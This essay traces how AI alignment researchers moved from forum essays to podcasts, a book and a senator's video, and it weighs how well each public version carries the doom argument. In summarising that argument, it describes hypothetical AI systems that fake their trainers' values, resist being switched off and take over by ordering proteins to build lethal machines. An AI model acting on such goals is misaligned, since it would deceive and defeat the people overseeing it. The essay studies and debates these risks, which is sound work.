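# Alignment researchers' move from forum essays to mass-audience advocacy

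## The forum argument, and why its authors turned to the public

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems, especially ones more capable than people, pursue the goals their makers intend. Some of them believe that failure could kill everyone. Until 2023 they made that case mostly to one another, in long posts on three online forums. LessWrong is a community blog about reasoning that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller site for researchers, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Since 2023 several of the same people have made the case on podcasts, in magazines, in a bestselling book and through campaigns to halt the training of stronger models.

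Yudkowsky was the best-known writer on the forums. In 2000 he and two others founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. According to MIRI's *Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), he had assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, decided that this was completely wrong, and turned the institute towards alignment around 2003. Other regular authors included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, and staff at Google DeepMind and other AI companies. They wrote for readers who knew the vocabulary and answered at length. Objections to a bold claim usually appeared further down the same page, sorted by readers' votes.

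### The argument, premise by premise

The best-known forum statement of the case is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which gives 43 numbered reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with human general problem-solving ability) will kill everyone. Yudkowsky called it "a poorly organized list of individual rants" and did not mean it as an introduction. He wrote for readers who already accepted two ideas, and referred other readers elsewhere. Orthogonality is the claim that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give a system reasons to seek the same intermediate things, such as resources and its own survival.

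Yudkowsky qualified his argument near the top in two ways that are easy to miss. First, he set a low bar for success, since he would accept an AGI that performed some world-changing engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Second, he thought the problem was solvable, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence (an AI better than the best humans at nearly every mental task) in six months. But he claimed that nobody was on course to do so in time and on the first attempt that counts.

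The list skips the basics, but Katja Grace (2022) laid them out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* before criticizing them. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or something comparably final.) The argument starts from the claim that very capable AI systems will pursue goals. Grace reports three reasons for this claim. Companies would rather give a system an objective than direct each step, training may produce goal-seeking that nobody asked for, and a system with inconsistent preferences has some reason to make them consistent, which would make it more single-minded over time.

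Grace doubted that these pressures lead to the dangerous kind of goal-seeking. The later steps of the argument need something close to a utility maximiser, a system that always takes whichever option scores best on one fixed measure and so has a use for every resource within reach. A machine made of a huge number of if-then rules might keep a house clean without looking for new ways to do it. If maximisers tend to do things their owners hate, customers will pay for something tamer. A system that tries to fix its inconsistent preferences also won't always succeed. Grace imagined one that prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas level with oranges, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and sets them equal to pears, but its preferences remain just as inconsistent.

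The second premise is that training does not reliably instil the intended goals. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than by writing a goal into it. Yudkowsky argued that scoring well on a measure need not create an inner aim that matches it. His evidence was human evolution. Natural selection optimised people's ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet people invented contraception. He added that nobody can read a network's aims from its numbers, that a system with the wrong aims could deliberately produce the right outputs, and that the human raters who supply many of the scores make systematic mistakes. A further difficulty is that the training has to happen while the system is too weak to do much harm, but the result has to hold once it is strong.

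Other researchers' strongest technical objections were to this argument. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano listed 19 agreements with Yudkowsky and 27 disagreements. He thought natural selection was a weak analogy because engineers can shape training deliberately, and suggested animal breeding as a better one. He expected that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way, at least within the range of behaviour that humans now show. He also saw no reason for a sudden leap from safe training to dangerous use, since developers can keep training a system as it gradually improves. Grace compared learning human values to learning what faces look like. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but a network that has learned from many photographs almost never does, and it might pick up human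 values in the same way. She allowed a large exception for systems that understand their situation and fake the values their trainers want, since these could have almost any underlying goal.

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, took a similar view in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said there was no particularly compelling argument that badly misaligned goals arise by default, but that the suggestive arguments were enough to justify a significant effort to prevent them. The dispute over this premise is therefore about how likely the failure is, and hardly anyone in it says the failure cannot happen.

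The next step in the argument is that most goals give a system reason to gain resources and resist correction. Yudkowsky's slogan was "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", meaning that a system given almost any errand has a reason to avoid being switched off. MIRI had tried and failed to describe mathematically an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. Yudkowsky compared training such an agent to teaching a system arithmetic while insisting that 222 plus 222 makes 555. The system might follow the exception on practice problems but not on new ones.

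Christiano thought MIRI's failure proved little, because MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established research fields solve routinely. Grace noted that the premise depends on goals that reach far into the future. Someone who cares only about winning the timed chess game they are playing has no reason to spend the afternoon raising money for better chess players.

A fourth premise is that a much more capable system would win. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an AI that gets onto the internet, emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, persuades somebody to mix the results in a beaker, and then builds microscopic machines that kill everybody at the same moment. He offered this as a lower bound on what such a system could do. Christiano agreed that people would have very little chance of keeping control of the future if extremely powerful unaligned systems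 were running somewhere, and that a takeover might look like an abrupt coup. But he did not believe Yudkowsky's story, arguing that slightly weaker systems would have transformed scientific research or killed people in more boring ways long before any AI could build such machines.

Last, there may be no second try, and Yudkowsky thought most of the danger came from this. Engineers normally learn from failures, but a failure of this kind would leave nobody to learn from it. A fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI too quick for people to correct mistakes on the way, would make matters worse by breaking many safeguards at once. Christiano agreed that humanity has to succeed the first time it runs a system able to take over. But he thought Yudkowsky kept going from there to the claim that experiments on weaker systems teach nothing useful beforehand, which Christiano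 rejected. He expected AI to speed up alignment research well before it became capable of catastrophe.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) gives some evidence of how widely specialists shared these doubts. Eight members of the team anonymously rated Yudkowsky's items. They agreed most readily that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could take over, that training a system on a measure does not give it a matching inner aim, and that accepting correction conflicts with the single-minded pursuit of an outcome. Two of them mostly agreed with the item on the first critical try but called it misleading, for Christiano's reason. The eight split over whether interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, could reveal a system's aims. The sample was small and came from one team, and some members rated one-sentence summaries instead of the original text.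 The team also acknowledged that people often accepted a statement while doubting that it implied much danger, and that a single score could not show the difference, so the agreement is probably shallower than it looks.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also argued that the world could not simply decide not to build AGI. Chips were everywhere, algorithms kept improving, and within two years of the leading group gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. Restraint by all the powerful actors would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. His alternative was a "pivotal act", in which the first group to have an AGI uses it to stop everyone else from building one. His example, which he said he did not actually advocate, was to burn all the graphics processors that AI runs on.

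The eight DeepMind researchers objected to few items in the 2022 list more than its claim that a worldwide halt was out of reach. Several thought that cooperation might at least buy time, and one expected most of the world's population to favour not building AGI. Christiano called restraint a difficult policy problem but still gave it better odds than Yudkowsky seemed to give human survival by any route. By 2024 MIRI was asking governments for a worldwide halt. Its premises about the danger had not changed, but its judgement of what governments might do had moved towards its critics' view.

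Christiano thought AI systems had "a good chance" of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, so these exchanges were not between believers and sceptics. His main complaint was that Yudkowsky was overconfident, raising many good considerations but then asserting far more than they supported. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* later treated the two men as representatives of lasting camps within the field. The forum member who posted *Christiano on agreement/disagreement with Yudkowsky* (2022) found Christiano's reply the better statement of their own view but remarked that it lacked the "rhetorical oomph" of Yudkowsky's original.

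### Why many researchers avoided the press

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which helps to run the movement of that name, made the most explicit argument against publicity. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017) compared mass media to the party game in which children whisper a message down a line. Its example was "earning to give", the idea that some people can do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating the money than by working for a charity. The philosopher William MacAskill had set out the idea and its conditions in a 15-page paper, but newspapers and magazines reduced it to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The post also warned that making people aware of an idea without making them sympathetic to it could reduce the number who might ever adopt it. The Centre therefore preferred long conversations and conferences, where listeners can ask questions.

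This was weak evidence, since it consisted of headlines about one idea and no one had measured what readers took away. There was also criticism from inside the movement. *Revisiting EA's media policy* objected that the worry about distortion presupposes a fixed, correct version of effective altruism, which fits badly with a movement that described itself as a question. The habit of not seeking coverage still persisted. In *EA will likely get more attention soon* (2022), staff from several organisations acknowledged that there had been "little or no pursuit of media coverage" by most groups in the movement for years, and that one result was public confusion about what the movement was.

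People had additional fears about AI in particular. *Alignment is hard communicating that is harder* reported a rough consensus among effective altruists that being blunt about the danger would cause "social havoc". A commenter on *Expanding the number of people aware of (and ideally, working on) the alignment problem* was happy for readers to talk to close friends but wanted them to be "very hesitant" about the public at large.

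The fullest discussion came afterwards, when a long-time LessWrong reader asked *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023). Some commenters gave practical reasons, such as that the field had been tiny and most of its members were computer scientists with no talent for talking to outsiders. They added that any media plan would have become outdated every couple of years, since nobody knew in advance which policies to ask for. One commenter had expected the subject to go mainstream and the quality of discussion to fall, and had taken a job at an AI company partly to advise its decision-makers. Another said, more harshly, that the field's thinkers had little faith in public conversation and sometimes discouraged people who wanted to try it.

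The public had heard warnings about AI before 2023. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019 and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* in 2020, all for general readers. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had publicized the warning widely. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion pointed to Robert Miles's YouTube channel, which dates from 2017, and to Kelsey Piper's articles for Vox from 2018. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote there that he had cut back his technical work in 2022 to write for wider audiences, partly because well-connected guests at a rich person's party had seemed so anxious about AI. He had also held back a finished paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4. In 2023 the people giving the warnings changed, as did how often they spoke and what they asked for.

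### The reasons they gave for the turn

MIRI grew pessimistic about research before it turned to the public. Nate Soares, then its director, wrote in December 2020 that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and a year later Yudkowsky saw no way out through hard work alone. OpenAI then released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. MIRI said that the new models were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which made the danger seem closer, and that they made outsiders willing to discuss it.

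The response from outsiders was also a surprise. Yudkowsky's February 2023 interview on the podcast Bankless and his March article in TIME both went down better than MIRI had expected, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI was struck by how many non-specialists reacted sensibly when they first heard about the problem, saying roughly that perhaps nobody should build the machines that pose it. Someone in the LessWrong discussion reported the same reaction from nearly everyone they had talked to outside the field, who found the point almost self-evident. Specialists had taken longer to reach this view. In December 2022, Grace still felt the need to argue in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that not building such machines deserved "at least consideration".

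These are impressions from people who had just decided to speak up, and visits to a web page do not measure agreement. The same LessWrong commenter supposed that most people's picture of the danger came from science-fiction films. If so, someone can accept the conclusion without having heard any of the five premises.

Not everyone welcomed the turn to the public. *Keep chasing AI safety press coverage* (2023) urged the field to seek as much attention as it could get, but some who replied thought this fit poorly with careful reasoning. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented in a footnote to the institute's strategy update. She argued that MIRI's advantage lay in research, and that technical arguments for government advisers and company decision-makers, ideally backed by experiments, were missing. One reader of the update objected that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches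 to alignment, which seemed too few to justify despair. Another feared that if alignment appeared to make progress in the next few years, MIRI would lose the credibility it needed to say anything else about AI risk.

In its *Communications Strategy* of May 2024, MIRI said it now aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier development (the training of the most capable models) everywhere. It wanted to reach policymakers, the advisers they trust and the general public, while still arguing with technical readers, because only they could hold it to a high standard. It declined to moderate its tone, and said that many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but gave a watered-down message in public. It planned a short book for general readers and an online reference for the nuance the book would leave out, and it left protests to others. Mitchell Howe's *MIRI Communications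 Team 2024 Recap* described many false starts at explaining technical ideas with upsetting implications to newcomers, and disagreements within the institute about how newcomers think.

### Five questions to ask of each public version

Comparing a forum post with a podcast or a book requires a standard that does not depend on whether the argument is right. The disputes of 2022 suggest five questions that could serve as that standard, and the forum version, like the others, does not do well on all of them.

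1. Are the premises stated? *AGI Ruin* covers most of them in detail, takes orthogonality and instrumental convergence for granted, and tells the reader so. A general audience cannot fill in those gaps. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a shorter list of ten points, exists because the longer one concentrates on open technical problems at the expense of the basics.

2. Is uncertainty stated? Yudkowsky wrote that some of his analysis was certainly mistaken, though not necessarily in a hopeful direction. Where a speaker gives a number, it also matters which number it is. The chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods is a conditional probability. The overall probability also counts the chance that nobody does, and it can be much lower.

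3. Are the strongest objections answered? Here the test is whether the audience hears the best replies from people who know the subject, such as Christiano's on learning from weaker systems, or only the easy ones. Christiano thought that *AGI Ruin* itself failed to engage with the most serious hopes for solving the problem.

4. Could an observation count against the claim? Grace followed each of her objections with a sketch of how the world would look if the objection were correct, which gives a reader something to check. The leading comment under MIRI's communications plan complained that its theories of doom made no new predictions about the years before doom and so appeared unfalsifiable. Defenders replied that endpoints can be easier to foresee than the path: scientists project the climate of 2100 without knowing next month's weather. Others answered that anyone who can do that should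 also have something to say about the climate of 2040.

5. Do corrections reach the audience? Christiano's reply went up in the same month as *AGI Ruin*, in front of largely the same readers, and a podcast audience has no equivalent. But the forums did not correct themselves automatically. One researcher had privately written out a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky and shared it only once Christiano had posted his. Yudkowsky wanted to know why it had stayed private, and asked whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did.

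## Long podcast interviews, from Bankless in 2023 to a senator's video in 2026

Bankless is a podcast about cryptocurrency and online finance. On 20 February 2023 its hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, released an interview with Yudkowsky titled *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. They had planned to end by asking how AI would fit with crypto and the metaverse, but by then neither saw the point. Adams recorded an opening warning advising listeners to skip the episode if they weren't ready for an existential crisis. The episode drew so much attention that forum members posted a *Full Transcript*. It shows how much of the forum argument reached people who had tuned in to hear about investing.

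### What the Bankless audience heard

Yudkowsky began by reassuring his hosts that ChatGPT posed no danger, because it wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong or really right. He was worried about superintelligence, which he explained in terms they would know. According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect everything investors know, so an ordinary person who thinks a share is too cheap is nearly always mistaken. A superintelligence, he said, would have that advantage over all of humanity on every question, including what to do next. He also compared it to Stockfish, a chess program whose moves no unaided human can improve on. Then he retold the story from *AGI Ruin* about emailed DNA orders and microscopic machines, again presenting it as only the plan he could think of himself.

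He stressed that there might be no second try. Given fifty years and unlimited retries, he said, people would learn to align AI the way scientists usually learn, by failing. He compared AI to a laundry detergent that spits out gold as you pile it up, until the pile reaches a size that nobody can calculate and sets the atmosphere on fire. The analogy combines several arguments: everyone has a reason to keep adding to the pile, the ingredients are too common to lock away, and there is no warning before the limit.

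He argued that training does not reliably instil the intended goals, relying mostly on the comparison with evolution from *AGI Ruin*, with condoms and people's taste for ice cream as his examples. He added that nobody could even get a powerful AI to copy a strawberry, cell by cell, without destroying the world as a side effect, so the difficulty did not depend on the subtleties of morality.

He covered other parts of the argument much more quickly. He reduced the claim that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources to one line, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you and "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else". To support it, he returned to the chess program. He argued that if everyone were still alive, the AI would prefer some other arrangement of their atoms, and a player that good does not settle for a worse position. The related claim that a system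 has reason to resist being switched off hardly came up.

He assumed that a very capable system would pursue a goal this single-mindedly. Stockfish does so because its designers gave it one measurable goal, and the comparison makes it look as if any very capable system would do the same. Grace had questioned this assumption at length a few months earlier, but a listener had no way of knowing that anyone doubted it.

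Asked how long the world had, Yudkowsky said "How the hell would I know?" and suggested that it could be three years or fifteen, though he doubted it would be fifty. He also guessed at what a text-predicting system might want, but called the guess wild and very unreliable. He was much surer how things would end, and compared this to knowing that the chess engine Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. He allowed that he might be wrong in some way that made the problem easier, but he didn't expect it and gave no probability.

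When Adams kept asking whether people would see the disaster coming, Yudkowsky made one of his more specific predictions, that superintelligence would kill everyone before lesser AI systems had killed one million people. The prediction would be false if weaker systems killed a million people first, or if somebody built a superintelligence and people survived it, but neither outcome would be much use as an early test.

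### What the hosts could and could not challenge

Adams described some of his questions as coming from his ten-year-old self. He asked why an AI couldn't behave like a gentle parent, or ignore people the way people mostly ignore ants. He also asked why people couldn't build good AIs to fight the bad ones, and why everyone couldn't just agree to be careful, given that the world has so far survived nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky answered each one. On good AIs, he said that nobody knows how to make one, so the first very powerful system would kill everyone before anything existed that could oppose it.

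The hosts could not test Yudkowsky's answers. Adams admitted in his introduction that he wanted to refute some of the claims but did not "know enough to fully disagree" with any of them. When Yudkowsky brought up natural selection, Hoffman checked that he had followed the biology, then asked how it paralleled AI. Neither host asked whether natural selection is much like training a neural network, which specialists would have asked first.

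Adams asked whether Yudkowsky's view was the consensus and invited him to make the strongest case for the other side. Yudkowsky said it was not the consensus, and then described his critics' state of mind. He said eminent scientists had made fun of the idea without engaging with it. He thought people who knew the arguments and still disagreed had the blind optimism of a young field, like the researchers who met at Dartmouth in the 1950s and expected ten people to make substantial progress on AI in two months. Some of that may be right, but a listener would not have learned what the critics believed.

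Near the end of the episode, Adams compared himself to a patient with a terminal diagnosis and asked which other doctors to see. Yudkowsky named Christiano as the person with a coherent technical view who disagreed with him, and suggested Robin Hanson, an economist who had debated him years before. Listeners who looked up Christiano would have found the best reply available, but the episode itself included none of his 27 disagreements.

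The hosts questioned Yudkowsky again in a follow-up session that included listeners' questions. One question was why an AI couldn't just leave Earth and let people be. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need to care about people only a tiny bit to spare them, but he thought that instilling this much care was as hard as instilling complete devotion. He compared it to a computer that runs Windows 11 only occasionally, which still needs somebody to write all of Windows 11.

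### Quintin Pope's written objections

The following month Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5 percent, posted a long reply on the forums. He had noticed people saying that optimists never addressed the pessimists' specific arguments, so he answered the interview passage by passage.

Pope's main target was the analogy with evolution. He divided any learner into three levels. The top level is the instructions that configure the learning, which are the genome in a person and the training code in an AI. The middle level stores what the learner has picked up, in the connections of a brain or the numbers in a network. The bottom level is the learner's activity as it applies what it has stored. Evolution could act on the top level but had almost no direct influence on the middle one. It also could not have rewarded early humans for caring about genetic fitness,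 because none of them had the concept. AI training adjusts the middle level directly, and a network trained on human writing will presumably have a concept of human values.

Pope did not accept that condoms show how a trained mind behaves in new surroundings, because a modern person is a new learner, raised from birth in those surroundings with roughly the same genome as their ancestors. Two learners with different experiences usually differ more than one learner does across settings, so he thought the analogy made AI look less predictable than it is. He also explained the taste for ice cream as something each person learns. Eating it activates the brain's reward circuits, which makes the person keener to find more. He concluded that AI developers should avoid rewarding bad actions. He admitted that this is harder than it sounds, because in modern training the reward often comes from another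 learned system whose makers don't know exactly what it will reward.

If Pope is right, evolution is poor evidence that training will almost certainly fail. He has not shown that training will succeed, however, and given his admission about rewards, much of the original worry still applies.

Yudkowsky had told Bankless that nothing in our ancestors' environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that our ancestors had both honey and animal fat. An equal mix of the two is about 41 percent sugar and 50 percent fat, compared with roughly 20 and 10 percent for ice cream. Someone defending the analogy conceded the point but replied that the analogy still held, though it was now harder to explain to a general audience.

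Pope next objected to Yudkowsky's request that listeners imagine a giant sphere of possible minds, with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Yudkowsky had said that the sphere contains minds kinder than any human, but that nobody knows how to pull one out. Pope called this picture "extremely misleading". When things can vary in many ways at once, the ones that actually occur tend to lie along thin strands with enormous gaps between them, so the size of the whole space is very little help in predicting where the next one will be.

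He argued that the relevant minds are the ones near-future training methods can produce, and he thought their range was small. Brains and leading AI systems both learn mainly by predicting, with a smaller amount of reward to steer them, and the AI systems learn mostly from text that people wrote. He mentioned a technique that limits a network with about 30 million adjustable numbers to 40 or fewer directions of variation, though he acknowledged that ordinary training is much less restrictive. One forum reader told Yudkowsky that this argument was the strongest part of the post, but doubted that it contradicted him. Yudkowsky came closest to answering it shortly afterwards, when the host of another interview put a similar idea to him.

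Pope also objected to the comparison with computer security. Yudkowsky had told Bankless that people who doubt security is hard have effectively no chance of building a secure operating system, and that he saw AI developers in the same position. He thought people who break systems learn the most about them, as in cryptography. Pope replied that security is hard because attackers adapt, so a defence that stops 99 percent of new attacks soon stops almost none. He argued that a training method that produces an AI with decent values 99 percent of the time would be close to a full solution, because the training process is not an adversary.

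Pope added that a security researcher can usually tell when something is broken, while alignment researchers argue for years about whether it is. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise human happiness and find it rewarding. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubted that Hibbard's plan would work, but he did not think this objection had refuted it, because the objection depended on hard-to-test beliefs about how powerful minds turn out.

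Pope granted that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an intelligent adversary. How well the security comparison fits therefore depends on whether training is likely to go badly wrong. They were already arguing about that, so the comparison is hard to use as independent evidence.

### Yudkowsky's reply, and the complaints about it

Yudkowsky first replied, "This is kinda long." He asked Pope to pick the strongest part so that he could use it to judge whether the rest was worth answering. He was also puzzled that anyone would choose to rebut an unrehearsed podcast for lay listeners, and suggested rebutting an item from *AGI Ruin* instead.

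Pope offered two parts, the one on evolution, where he most wanted an answer, and the one on self-improvement, where he thought his case was strongest. Yudkowsky had used the game of Go to show how fast AI can pass human ability, and had added that the Go programs did this without getting smarter as they ran. Pope took this to mean that current systems don't improve during training, which would be false. He had "straightforwardly completely misunderstood", Yudkowsky told him. Yudkowsky had meant that a finished model such as GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time somebody uses it.

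Pope added the correction to his post and argued that the corrected claim was wrong too. He said developers can already build systems that keep learning in use, but mostly choose not to because it costs more and lets users corrupt the model. He therefore did not expect removing that limitation to produce a great leap. Yudkowsky did not address evolution in that exchange.

Several readers were angry. One pointed out that people in the field were always complaining that outsiders didn't engage with their ideas, and Pope had done so. Another thought that anyone calling for policies that might raise the risk of war had a duty to answer serious criticism of the reasons for them. Others defended Yudkowsky, saying that he had already debated Christiano, Shah and other critics at length, and that asking for someone's best point was better than ignoring them. One commenter thought Yudkowsky had mistaken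 the purpose of the post, saying that Pope was writing for people who had heard Yudkowsky's arguments and didn't need a reply from Yudkowsky to do that.

Pope had already addressed one item from *AGI Ruin* seven months earlier, in a post criticising its use of evolution. In those seven months, the post had drawn less than 5 percent as many comments as his reply to the podcast drew in a day. Even specialists preferred to discuss the popular version of the argument.

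### A better-prepared host

That April, Dwarkesh Patel released a four-hour interview with Yudkowsky on the Dwarkesh Podcast, titled *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. In the episode notes, Patel wrote that he had spent the time trying to come up with reasons why AI might not kill everyone, while Yudkowsky explained why he was wrong. Patel pointed listeners in a hurry to a section of nearly 70 minutes on the main reasons he still thought doom unlikely.

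Yudkowsky and Patel recorded their interview the day after TIME published Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide shutdown, and Patel opened by asking what the article was for. On Bankless, Yudkowsky had said that anybody hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem. He still thought governments were unlikely to act, but friends had told him that people outside the technology industry were open to a shutdown, so it seemed foolish not to say what ought to be done.

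Patel then pressed objections much like Christiano's and Pope's. He asked whether people bred to be friendly and clever wouldn't turn out that way. Yudkowsky replied that breeders start with minds very like their own and still get side effects they didn't choose. Patel suggested that AI systems also start close to human psychology, since they learn from human writing. Yudkowsky compared such a system to an actor. He said that the woman playing Buffy the Vampire Slayer does not turn into Buffy, and that a system that has to predict everyone on the internet similarly learns to switch between roles.

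Patel thought a child was a better comparison, because children told to be nice usually become nice and don't spend twenty years pretending. Yudkowsky answered that his parents had raised him as an Orthodox Jew, and he had learned to pretend. Patel replied that most people brought up in a religion stay in it. Yudkowsky said that religions had been through a selection process that weeded out the ones people leave, and that one invented by aliens would lose far more of its followers.

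Patel asked whether training on human text at least made a good outcome more likely than training with no human influence at all. Yudkowsky said that it might be ten times more likely, "0% instead of 0%". Patel objected that being wary is very different from having no hope, particularly when neither of them knew what was happening inside these systems. The Bankless hosts had never made Yudkowsky say how much a favourable consideration would change his view, but Patel's questions showed listeners that it would change almost nothing.

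On evolution, Patel pointed out that people still want children, so perhaps they haven't drifted so far from what evolution selected for. Yudkowsky answered that nobody had yet offered them something better. He thought many parents would replace their child's DNA with another material if it made the child healthier and a bit smarter. Patel wanted to go by the evidence so far. Yudkowsky replied that by the same reasoning the calendar would never reach 2024, since it never had before. Neither changed his mind, but they found that they disagreed about whether people's behaviour with today's options is good evidence of what they would do with far better ones.

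Yudkowsky also admitted to Patel that GPT-4 had got further than he expected just from building larger versions of the same design, and that AI was spending longer near human level than he had pictured. He thought he had found the end point easier to imagine than the strange period before it. When Patel asked how this had changed his model of intelligence, he said "Very little," but he said he would no longer rule out GPT-6 ending the world.

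Another exchange brought the forum dispute to the public. Patel argued that AI systems could help with alignment research, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Yudkowsky replied that effective altruists had been arguing for ten years over whether to believe him or Christiano. He said that if they couldn't settle a disagreement between two honest humans, they would do worse with alien and possibly dishonest AI systems. It is a good argument, but the audience had to judge it without hearing Christiano's view.

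Forum members welcomed Yudkowsky's interviews. The LessWrong member who posted *Eliezer on the Lunar Society podcast*, which used the show's name at the time, was glad to see him on "a real media blitz tour". Someone who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum had learned Yudkowsky's views more efficiently from it than from his posts, but hoped that he would next face people who knew the subject better.

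### From podcasts to a senator's video

Later interviewers could draw on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Spencer Greenberg opened by asking Soares, "If we build superhuman AI, is it going to kill us all?" The "if" usefully limits the question to what would follow from building such a system, leaving aside whether anyone will. The episode's description also raises the question of whether the "death sentence" is a realistic prediction or a worst-case thought experiment.

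That distinction was easier to miss in March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video of his conversation in Berkeley with Yudkowsky, Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*. The Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026) recounted the exchange. Sanders asked for the worst-case scenario, and Yudkowsky answered that AI would eventually become so much more powerful than people that it would not need them and would discard them. When Sanders asked what that meant, Yudkowsky told him to think of everyone dying. Kokotajlo compared it to habitat loss, through which people have driven many species to extinction without setting out to kill them. Yudkowsky was describing the outcome he expects if somebody builds superintelligence, but because Sanders had asked for the worst case, a viewer could take it for the worst of several possibilities.

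One of Sanders's staff asked why people couldn't just switch the AI off. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence would be an intelligent opponent. It would not kill people while it still needed them to run the power stations, and it would notice if they moved to cut it off. Soares added that by the time AI became a threat, society would certainly not have prepared the infrastructure to shut it down safely. The video gave the public the argument about resisting shutdown, which Bankless had barely covered. In yomoyomo's account, though, nobody explains why training would give a system the wrong goals, and none of the guests disagrees with the others.

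Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, also appeared in a video with Sanders about superhuman AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes him telling video makers that the field's technical vocabulary means nothing to most people. He learned how to talk about the subject by practicing on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. He would say "I think we might all die" and wait for them to ask what he meant.

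The newspaper called the Sanders video viral but gave no view count. Its figures for other videos show how much viewership depends on whose channel carries the message. ControlAI, a British campaign group, had drawn just over 8,000 views for everything on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. SciShow's Hank Green has also interviewed Sanders, critics of AI companies' hype, and one of the book's authors on his personal channel, without sponsorship. Green leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. His viewers can therefore hear opposing views through a host they already trust, though in separate episodes where the guests can't question one another.

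Sanders continued with the subject in April, when he held a livestreamed panel of about 75 minutes with American and Chinese researchers, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat from AI* (2026). In September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Crediting the Berkeley conversation with this would go too far, since he was already worried about the speed of AI and robotics when he arrived.

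### What length buys, and what speech costs

The Bankless episode passed over one of the most disputed premises, even though a long interview has room for all of them. Coverage depends on what the guest thinks to say and the host thinks to ask. The extra time was valuable in Patel's case because he had come with objections and could raise a second one when his guest answered the first. When a host hasn't prepared in that way, a confident guest mainly gets more chances to persuade.

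Listeners to a long conversation can also hear which questions make a speaker hesitate. Yudkowsky told Bankless that he had no good organised answer on what people should do, and that the episode would probably do more harm than good by attracting people with bad ideas for solving alignment. A polished article would probably have left that out. But hesitation is only a rough guide to how uncertain a claim is, since he was relaxed and fluent about ice cream even though he got a fact wrong.

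Claims are hard to check during a conversation. When Patel said that a method of training from human ratings had worked on GPT-2 and then on GPT-3, Yudkowsky wondered aloud whether anyone had used it on GPT-2. OpenAI had done so in 2019, but neither man settled the question. Speech also comes without references. On Bankless, Yudkowsky told listeners to search for his reply to one critic, the AI researcher François Chollet. But as a commenter under Pope's post pointed out, nobody mentioned *AGI Ruin*, so a newcomer who wanted the fuller argument would not have known it existed.

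Even specialists can misunderstand a spoken argument. Yudkowsky had told Bankless that if you make a mistake while building your first rocket, it would be surprising for the mistake to send the rocket twice as high on half the fuel. Pope thought Yudkowsky was talking about his own possible mistakes, and objected that Yudkowsky was the one predicting that the rocket would fail, so a mistake in his reasoning ought to be good news. Pope saw that the passage might be about the optimists' mistakes only when he typed it out. He had also been confused about self-improvement, though he had followed the subject for years and was listening closely enough to write a rebuttal. Someone hearing the argument for the first time while driving to work could easily misunderstand more of it.

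Clips lose more of the context. Bankless opened its episode with a clip of Yudkowsky saying that "the last winds" were starting to blow and the fabric of reality was starting to fray. The clip included his next remark, that this technology alone could not end the world. It left out what he had said just before, that he hoped progress would stall for ten years but didn't expect it to.

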